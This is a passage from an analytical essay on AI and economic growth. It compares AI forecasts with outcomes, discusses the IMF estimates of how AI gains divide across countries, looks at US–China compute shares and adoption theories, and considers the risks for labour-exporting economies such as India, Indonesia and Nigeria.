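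Hatzius expects AI's boost to growth to peak in late 2026 or early 2027, because investment will keep rising but more slowly. A slower increase is enough to reduce growth. If investment rises by $200 billion one year and $100 billion the next, it adds half as much to demand in the second year, even though total investment is at a record.

### Growth without returns

Investors in the BRICs learned that a country can grow quickly while its shares do badly, and AI companies' shares could also do badly even if AI grows quickly. If companies spend $600 billion in one year on equipment that lasts five years and want a 10% return, that equipment has to bring in about $160 billion a year after running costs. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, was running at about $100 billion a year in July 2026. The comparison is rough, because cloud companies also earn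 money from other customers and expect sales to grow, but it shows that investors are already counting on a lot of growth.

If competition pushes the price of AI close to its cost, most of the benefit will go to the people and firms that use it. GDP could then grow quickly while many of the companies that built the data centres lose money.

The reverse mistake is to judge AI's effect on growth by profits. Lichtenberg quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, as concluding that AI has "delivered zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". In Slok's figures, profit margins are rising at the seven largest technology companies and flat across the rest of the S&P 500. Flat margins alone don't show that AI is useless, because if all firms cut their costs, they may have to pass the savings on to customers. His stronger evidence is that inflation-adjusted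 revenue per worker is also flat outside the big technology companies.

Hatzius expects the investment to eventually raise productivity and profits, though he thinks job losses will weigh on the economy first, but Slok doubts that ordinary companies will easily turn cheap AI into higher revenue. So far, owners are doing better than workers across American business. BLS reports that workers received 52.7% of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since its records began in 1947, but the figures don't show how much of the decline, if any, AI caused.

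### The forecasts that were too low

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored recent AI forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most were too low. This is evidence against a lesson the BRICs record might suggest, that forecasts of fast change should usually be lowered.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
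| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
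| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | AI 2027: $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| Effect on GDP and employment by now | Most forecasters: small | small |

The revenue figures are annualised, so they show what a company would earn in a year at its current pace. AI 2027 is a scenario published in 2025 in which AI soon surpasses humans and speeds up its own development. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in that scenario.

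Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts were closer, and only company leaders were generally too optimistic. Todd estimates that what these leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress before. According to Gizmodo, experts in 2022 expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Earlier forecasts may have overestimated progress. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

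The results in Todd's eight-row table are not fully independent, because all the capability forecasts were too low for much the same reason: AI has improved faster since 2024 than it did before. Eighteen months is also a short time over which to judge forecasts. The BRICs were far ahead of their projections in 2010, seven years after the paper came out, but two of them were far behind by 2025.

AI revenue could still follow the BRICs' path, because customers can leave and prices can fall. Todd predicted that the leading AI companies would earn $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, but thinks this may be too high.

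AI's abilities differed from what forecasters expected, but this had little effect on GDP. AI scored almost three times as high on FrontierMath as Todd expected, and the economy hardly changed. Even $100 billion of AI revenue is only about 0.3% of US GDP, and some of it comes from abroad or replaces spending on other software. Knowing every test score in advance would have given a forecaster little reason to raise a GDP forecast for 2026.

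This fits Karger and colleagues' finding that economists disagree far more about AI's economic effects than about how good it will become. Good forecasts of AI's abilities help predict growth only if we also know how quickly firms will adopt AI. So far, the cautious forecasters have been right about the pace of adoption.

### The frontier was outside the BRICs model

The 2003 BRICs model assumed that US productivity would grow at a constant rate, and nearly all its errors were about how fast other countries would catch up. AI growth forecasts are about whether that US rate will change, and the model's errors provide very little evidence on that question.

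The accurate projections also provide little evidence about whether AI will change growth at the economic frontier. The OECD's 2012 projection for US growth was almost exactly right because American growth stayed close to its old rate. This shows that assuming steady frontier growth works when growth stays steady, which both optimists and sceptics about AI would accept.

Catch-up growth also ends eventually, because a country runs out of foreign technology to copy. Nobody knows of a similar limit on new technology, although tasks that AI can't speed up might hold back growth for a long time.

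Regression to the mean is also hard to apply to AI growth forecasts. Pritchett and Summers found that only 20–33% of a difference in growth between countries carries over into the next decade. That figure compares countries with each other. It can't show whether faster technical progress will last, because such progress could raise the average growth rate.

Fast progress in a technology sometimes lasts and sometimes stops. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for roughly half a century, but airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. In early 2025 Todd could not tell whether AI's faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the earlier rate, so he often forecast something halfway between. Assuming regression to the mean would have led to much the same forecasts, and they turned out too low. This is only one technology over a short period, but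 it is a reason not to assume that progress in AI's abilities will regress to the mean as countries' growth rates tend to.

### Steady growth or repeated acceleration?

No earlier case is quite like AI, so forecasters look for a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to serve as a guide. One choice is American growth since the 19th century, which has stayed near 2% a year per person through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. The other is world economic growth over many centuries, which accelerated enormously. The table uses estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison.

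| Period | World GDP growth a year | US growth per head a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1820 | 0.3% | |
| 1820–70 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1913–50 | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| 1950–73 | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 1973–2001 | 3.1% | 1.9% |

The US column suggests that even very important technologies don't change growth much. EIG, an American research group, notes that earlier technologies with uses across the economy did speed up productivity growth, but that in the US the speedups were temporary. On this view, AI may keep growth near 2% as the gains from older technologies run out, much as computers did.

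In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) use "normal" to group AI with technologies such as electricity, whose effects were huge but spread slowly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, also use the history of automation to argue that "weak links", the slow-improving tasks that others depend on, limit any growth explosion.

In the world column, by contrast, growth rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy until 1973. Economists explain this with a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, better ideas raised output, and higher output fed more people. Someone in 1500 who expected growth to stay at its historical average would not have predicted the industrial revolution.

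But extrapolating the acceleration has failed badly since then. If the growth rate had stayed in the same proportion to the size of the economy as in 1950–73, it would have been about 8% in 1973 and would have risen fast enough to make output infinite around 1985. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, when the actual population was about 8 billion.

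A good explanation for the failure is that people had fewer children as they became richer, so higher output stopped producing more people and the loop broke. AI could restore the loop, because a company with more money can run more copies of an AI researcher within weeks. Warsh made a cautious version of this argument in November. According to Rugaber, he said AI could keep growth well above its historical norm if it helps produce a wider range of ideas.

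The choice between the two histories therefore depends mostly on how much of research AI can do without people. If people remain essential to a large part of it, the loop stays broken and the American record is the better guide. If AI can do almost all of it, including physical experiments, the American record is much less useful, because in every decade it covers, the number of researchers grew only as fast as people could train them. The American record deserves far more weight for the next few years, since AI's measured effect on productivity is still small and firms are adopting it slowly, but it deserves less weight for 2050.

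Averaging two growth scenarios can mislead. Suppose a forecaster sees a 90% chance that growth stays at 2% a year for ten years and a 10% chance that it reaches 15%. The economy ends up either 1.2 or 4 times its current size. The probability-weighted average is 1.5 times, which implies growth of about 4% a year, a rate the forecaster doesn't expect in either scenario.

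## Can AI forecasts tell which countries will gain power?

Most forecasters expect AI to help rich countries more than poor ones over the next decade, and the United States most of all. But a few government decisions could outweigh these differences, which are small compared with existing gaps in growth. The forecasts are therefore a poor guide to which countries will gain power, though they show reasonably well which start in a strong position.

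### How the IMF's model divides the gains

The most detailed estimates come from an IMF working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), *The Global Impact of AI*. They assume that AI raises TFP by a certain amount in a benchmark country, then scale that gain for each region:

TFP gain = benchmark gain × relative preparedness × relative exposure × access

Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that overlap heavily with what AI can do. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access is 1 if a country can freely get the chips, data and software it needs, and lower if it can't.

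China's AI preparedness score is 0.64, or 83% of the US score of 0.77. Its exposure to AI is also lower, mainly because manufacturing makes up more of its economy. A rough calculation that weights each sector by its output puts Chinese exposure at about 62% of the US level. Multiplying the two percentages gives China about half of the US productivity gain.

Cerutti and colleagues then ran these gains through a model of the world economy that includes trade and investment.

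| Region | Preparedness | GDP gain after ten years, low case | GDP gain after ten years, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies | 0.73 | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| EU and Switzerland | 0.68 | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 0.64 | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging Latin America, Middle East and Africa | 0.50 | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging Asia (with India and Indonesia) and Russia | 0.50 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
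| Low-income countries (with Nigeria) | 0.35 | 0.9% | 2.7% |

The US gains twice as much as the low-income countries, but over ten years the difference has little effect on the relative sizes of their economies. In the high case, China's economy ends up at about 63% of the size of America's instead of 64%. India loses about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year relative to the US. Daly and Gedminas project that India will grow about three points faster than the US in the 2030s, so it would still be catching up, only slightly more slowly.

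The size of any divergence depends mostly on AI's total effect, and the result changes if that effect is much larger. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI raises US GDP by 32% by 2030. If India got the same fraction of the American gain as in the IMF model, its GDP would rise by 18%. It would then lose nearly three percentage points of growth a year relative to the US, or about three quarters of its projected growth lead for the late 2020s.

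Two other studies find that rich countries gain more. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements, covers 56 economies and 16 industries and finds larger short-run gains where knowledge work is common and infrastructure is good. An OECD paper, *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), projects smaller gains for poorer countries because they have few knowledge-intensive services. The agreement among the three studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three assume that AI helps most where office work is already common. If AI is instead most valuable where doctors, teachers and engineers are scarce, all three could be wrong.

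According to Entrepreneur India's *AI and the Global Economy* (2025), the World Trade Organization (WTO) projects that AI will raise world GDP by 12 to 13% by 2040, with unequal gains unless poorer countries invest in infrastructure and skills. Other estimates vary so widely that a range of one percentage point is much too narrow to describe the uncertainty.

### A second Great Divergence?

The Great Divergence is historians' name for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. In *The Next Great Divergence*, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) describes how the income gap between regions grew from almost nothing in 1800 to a very large one by 1900, and warns that AI could have a similar effect.

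The warning is based on differences in use as well as in technology. AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, and UNDP estimates that nearly 70% of them are in developing countries. But two in three people use it in some rich countries, compared with about 5% in many poor ones. Schellekens (2025), UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, adds that only one in four city dwellers in the region and fewer than one in five people in the countryside can use basic spreadsheet functions. He also cites research by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who found that new technologies now reach poor countries much sooner than before, but that the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively people use them has grown.

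UNDP shows that poor countries are badly prepared, but it doesn't forecast how far incomes will diverge. Poor countries were also badly prepared in the 1990s, just before they began to catch up.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers views the same possibility more favorably in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). It compares countries' AI investment, performance and adoption, and finds the US first on most measures, China second and the EU third. The Council doesn't estimate the resulting income gap either, and the studies it collects put AI's effect on GDP anywhere from 1% to more than 45%.

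The Council argues that AI investment was already adding 1.3% a year to US GDP in early 2025, which "seemingly" rules out the lowest of these estimates. This doesn't follow, because the low estimates are about the gains from using AI, not the spending on data centres.

### Who owns the computing power?

Training and running AI models takes many specialised chips, and most of these chips are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. The Council's figure of 74% for the US comes from an older Epoch AI dataset for May 2025, which put China at 15% but covered only 10 to 20% of the world's computing clusters.

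| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power added since 2022 | 72% of world total | about 10% |
| Private AI investment, 2024 | $109 billion | $9 billion |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |

The 2024 investment figures come from the Council, and the 2025 figures come from the website *US vs China*, which credits Stanford's AI Index. They exaggerate the gap because they leave out government spending, which provides much of China's AI money. The Council cites an estimate of $56 billion in Chinese public spending in 2025. With that added to the Chinese total, American investment is about four times China's rather than 23 times, without counting any US government spending.

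China's computing power is also hard to measure. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data as lower bounds, and Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total. Still, the estimates are fairly consistent. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia chip), which implies about 2 million for China in total. That is around 12% of the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

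The world's AI computing power has been growing 3.3-fold a year. If China's grows at the same rate, it will reach today's American level, seven times its own, in about 20 months. That delay could leave the leader far ahead if AI greatly speeds up AI research, but it would matter little if firms take ten years to reorganise around AI.

China may also fall further behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* nevertheless assumes that China's share of world computing power will rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031.

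The gap between the best models is much smaller. According to *US vs China*, the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7 percentage points in early 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), from the American think tank RAND, predicted that China would catch up during 2025. It argued that this would matter less than it seemed, because the country with more chips can run more copies of its models across its economy.

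### Does the inventor or the adopter win?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, expects the US to pull ahead. Its essay *Why America Wins* argues that "in the end, it all comes down to compute." The US and its allies control the equipment that makes the best chips, so they can limit how many China gets.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, changes the balance of power when one country spreads it through its whole economy faster than its rivals. He thinks people who ask who will invent the best technology are asking the wrong question. Spreading a technology that widely takes decades and a large supply of ordinary engineers.

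The task formula shows how a country with older AI could gain more than the country with the best AI by using it more widely. Suppose one country has the best AI, which saves 30% of the cost of a task, and uses it for 20% of its work. Another has older AI that saves 25% and uses it for 40% of its work. The first country's productivity rises 6% and the second's rises 10%.

Ding's historical evidence comes mainly from three industrial revolutions:

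- **Britain, from the late 18th century:** Britain had many mechanics and engineers, and associations that connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. Machines therefore spread quickly beyond the textile mills.
- **The US and Germany, from the late 19th century:** Germany had the star chemists and dominated the chemical industry, but American firms spread machine tools and standardised manufacturing much more widely. On Maddison's estimates, German income per head was still only about 69% of the American level in 1913.
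- **The US and Japan, in the late 20th century:** Japan led in consumer electronics and semiconductors, but computers spread faster through the American economy.

He also tests the idea on a larger set of countries by comparing their software engineering skills with how widely they adopted computers. The Japanese case is the most useful because the rival theory made a clear prediction that failed. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book, Wellisz (2024) recalls how much American policymakers in the 1980s feared that Japan's lead in these industries would make it the largest economic power.

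In Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Daniel Drezner objects that Ding's theory works only in hindsight, since it gives no way to tell in advance which technology will prove general-purpose. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen make a similar complaint about institutions. They want to know beforehand which kinds of schools and training produce fast adoption, so that nobody can infer good institutions from a technology's spread. Goldman Sachs's condition of "growth-supportive policy" has the same weakness.

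David Kang argues that Japan was never likely to catch up with the US but that China is. Population alone makes this plausible. Japan had about half as many people as the US, so it needed about twice the American income per head to have the larger economy, however fast it adopted computers. Ding's theory, though, is about productivity. In an interview with the think tank ECIPE (2025), he said his book doesn't try to fully explain Britain's rise, only how technology contributed to it.

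For now both theories point to the US. Ding judged in his book that it was better placed to spread AI skills through its economy. If the US stays ahead, supporters of either theory could say they were right. A real test would come if China adopted AI much more widely than the US with far fewer chips. A Chinese government plan from August 2025 aims for more than 70% use of AI agents and devices by 2027. JPMorganChase counts this push for adoption, along with low-cost models and abundant energy, among China's main strengths.

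The two views are also closer than they sound, because a country can't adopt AI widely without the chips to run it. Wei and Solingen raise the possibility that AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. If AI can install itself, train staff and rewrite old software, a shortage of engineers will matter much less than it did with electricity, and a shortage of chips will matter more.

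### Armies adopt slowly too

AI could change military power without visibly affecting GDP. In Ukraine, some drones can steer themselves to a target after jamming cuts their radio link, and they cost a tiny fraction as much as the tanks they destroy. Ukraine has fought for years against Russia, whose economy is more than ten times larger, though Western weapons and money explain much of that.

An army also needs only a small part of a country's computing power, so a tenth of the world total may be plenty for China's military. Since armed forces usually take years to buy equipment and train with it, a lead of several months in AI models may matter less than how quickly commanders use what they have. However, Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) warns that connecting AI models to sensors and critical infrastructure gives attackers many more ways in. The country whose economy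 grows most from adopting AI widely could therefore also have the most to lose in a cyberwar.

### What happens to countries that export cheap labour?

Many poor countries grew by doing work for rich ones at lower wages, first in factories and later in call centres and software offices. Schellekens names Viet Nam and the Philippines as countries where AI could displace workers in vulnerable industries while the government lacks the money to retrain them.

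Suppose an American company pays a call centre in Manila $8 for an hour of work, and AI can do the same work for $5. The company saves $3. The Philippines loses $8 of export income, or a net $4 if the worker finds another job that produces $4 an hour. In both cases the Philippines loses more than the company saves, and the $5 goes to whoever owns the AI.

In the IMF formula, the call-centre job counts as highly exposed and therefore as a source of productivity gains for the Philippines, even though the foreign customer might stop buying the service. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't include unemployment. They also cite a 2022 study by Cristian Alonso and others, in which robots that replace unskilled workers benefit rich countries and can reduce GDP in developing ones.

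Other exporters are benefiting from AI. Asia supplies 65% of the world's exports of AI-related goods, with China at 18% and Taiwan at 12%, according to Allianz Trade figures in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. A country that sells chips and servers profits from the investment boom even if its own firms hardly use AI, but it will also suffer if the boom ends.

### India, Indonesia and Nigeria

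Goldman Sachs's 2022 projections put India, Indonesia and Nigeria among the world's five largest economies in 2075. That ranking depends on poorer countries' incomes catching up with richer ones' over decades, which AI could help or hinder.

**India** has the exports most exposed to AI. It sells services worth about 10% of its GDP abroad, many of them software and office work. If AI destroyed a third of those exports over ten years and the workers produced nothing else, India would lose about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. That would hurt the cities that depend on the industry, but India would still grow much faster than the US. Indian firms could also use AI to sell more advanced services, in which case exports might rise.

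**Indonesia** depends more on commodities and manufacturing, so today's AI affects its exports less directly. The greater danger is that robots make low wages less of an advantage before many more factories move there. Its preparedness score of 0.52 is slightly higher than India's 0.49.

**Nigeria** scores 0.34, less than half the US level, and many of its people work in farming and manual jobs that AI barely affects. In the short run, this limits both its job losses and its gains. In the long run, it may have the most at stake, because its projected rise relies heavily on a fast-growing workforce. If machines can do much of the work, having more young workers is a smaller advantage.

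Better preparation would help only partly. When Cerutti and colleagues raise the average preparedness score of the group that includes India and Indonesia from 0.50 to 0.63, the score of its best-prepared member, the formula gives a productivity gain about a quarter larger. If these countries' access to AI technology instead falls by half, emerging and low-income economies lose about one percentage point of GDP on average.

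The case for optimism is that poorer countries catch up by copying richer ones, and AI may make copying easier. Automated diagnosis, for example, helps a clinic with no specialist more than a hospital with ten. Cerutti and colleagues point to Kenya, where the payment service M-Pesa brought banking to people who had never had a bank branch. They also note that China's DeepSeek built an advanced model at much lower cost than its American rivals, which suggests that poorer countries may not need the most expensive chips.

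The 2003 BRICs model assumed that any speedup at the technological frontier reached every country in full and at once. In the IMF's high case, emerging Asia gets a little over half of the American GDP gain. Nobody yet has good evidence for either share, and the share that reaches India could matter more for the country than anything in its own AI policy.

### Policies that could change

Each of these forecasts holds constant some policies that governments are already changing. The IMF's limited-access scenario restricts AI technology for every emerging economy except China, even though China is the main target of American export controls. The model therefore does not estimate how those controls affect the balance between the United States and China.

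The controls keep changing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that official sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China paused after the US tightened its rules, and that Nvidia then prepared to export the more advanced H200. If the US dropped the controls and China's share of computing power rose to 20% while America's fell to 62%, China's lag would shrink from about 20 months to 11. The AI Futures Project instead expects tighter rules once the White House takes an AI arms race more seriously.

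Energy could matter as much as chips. The Council cites forecasts that AI data centres will use 7 to 12% of US electricity by 2028, up from 4% in 2023. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the US, so the American lead would matter less if power became the main bottleneck. The Council also counts on deregulation to add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to US growth every year until 2045, which would require the policies to survive five presidential elections.

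None of the models includes migration, even though many of America's AI researchers were born abroad, a large number of them in China. In September 2025 the US government imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main route for skilled foreign workers. If more foreign researchers stay in their home countries or move elsewhere, a forecast that extends today's American lead will be too favourable to the US.

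### How far could AI move the overtaking date?

China's economy would overtake the US economy in 22 years if it grew two percentage points a year faster. The table adds a hypothetical AI boost of one percentage point to annual growth, first for the US and then for China.

| Who gets the bonus | Years to overtake if it lasts ten years | Years to overtake if it is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country, or both | 22 | 22 |
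| Only the US | 27 | 43 |
| Only China | 17 | 14 |

A permanent bonus delays the date by 21 years if only the US gets it and brings it forward by eight if only China does. If both get it, the date doesn't move. No forecaster can yet say which country would get it. The IMF's estimates imply a much smaller change. In its high case, the US advantage over China is about 0.2 percentage points a year for ten years, which delays the date by about a year.

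AI could also soften China's slowdown, because AI that replaces workers would be especially useful to a country with a shrinking workforce.

Even AI's effect on exchange rates is uncertain. In the Goldman Sachs model, faster productivity growth makes a currency rise, but Cerutti and colleagues find the reverse for AI. In their model, AI greatly raises American productivity in services such as health care and education. Those services become cheaper relative to the same services abroad, so the dollar falls in real terms. A country could therefore gain the most output from AI but lose part of that gain when economists convert its GDP into another currency.
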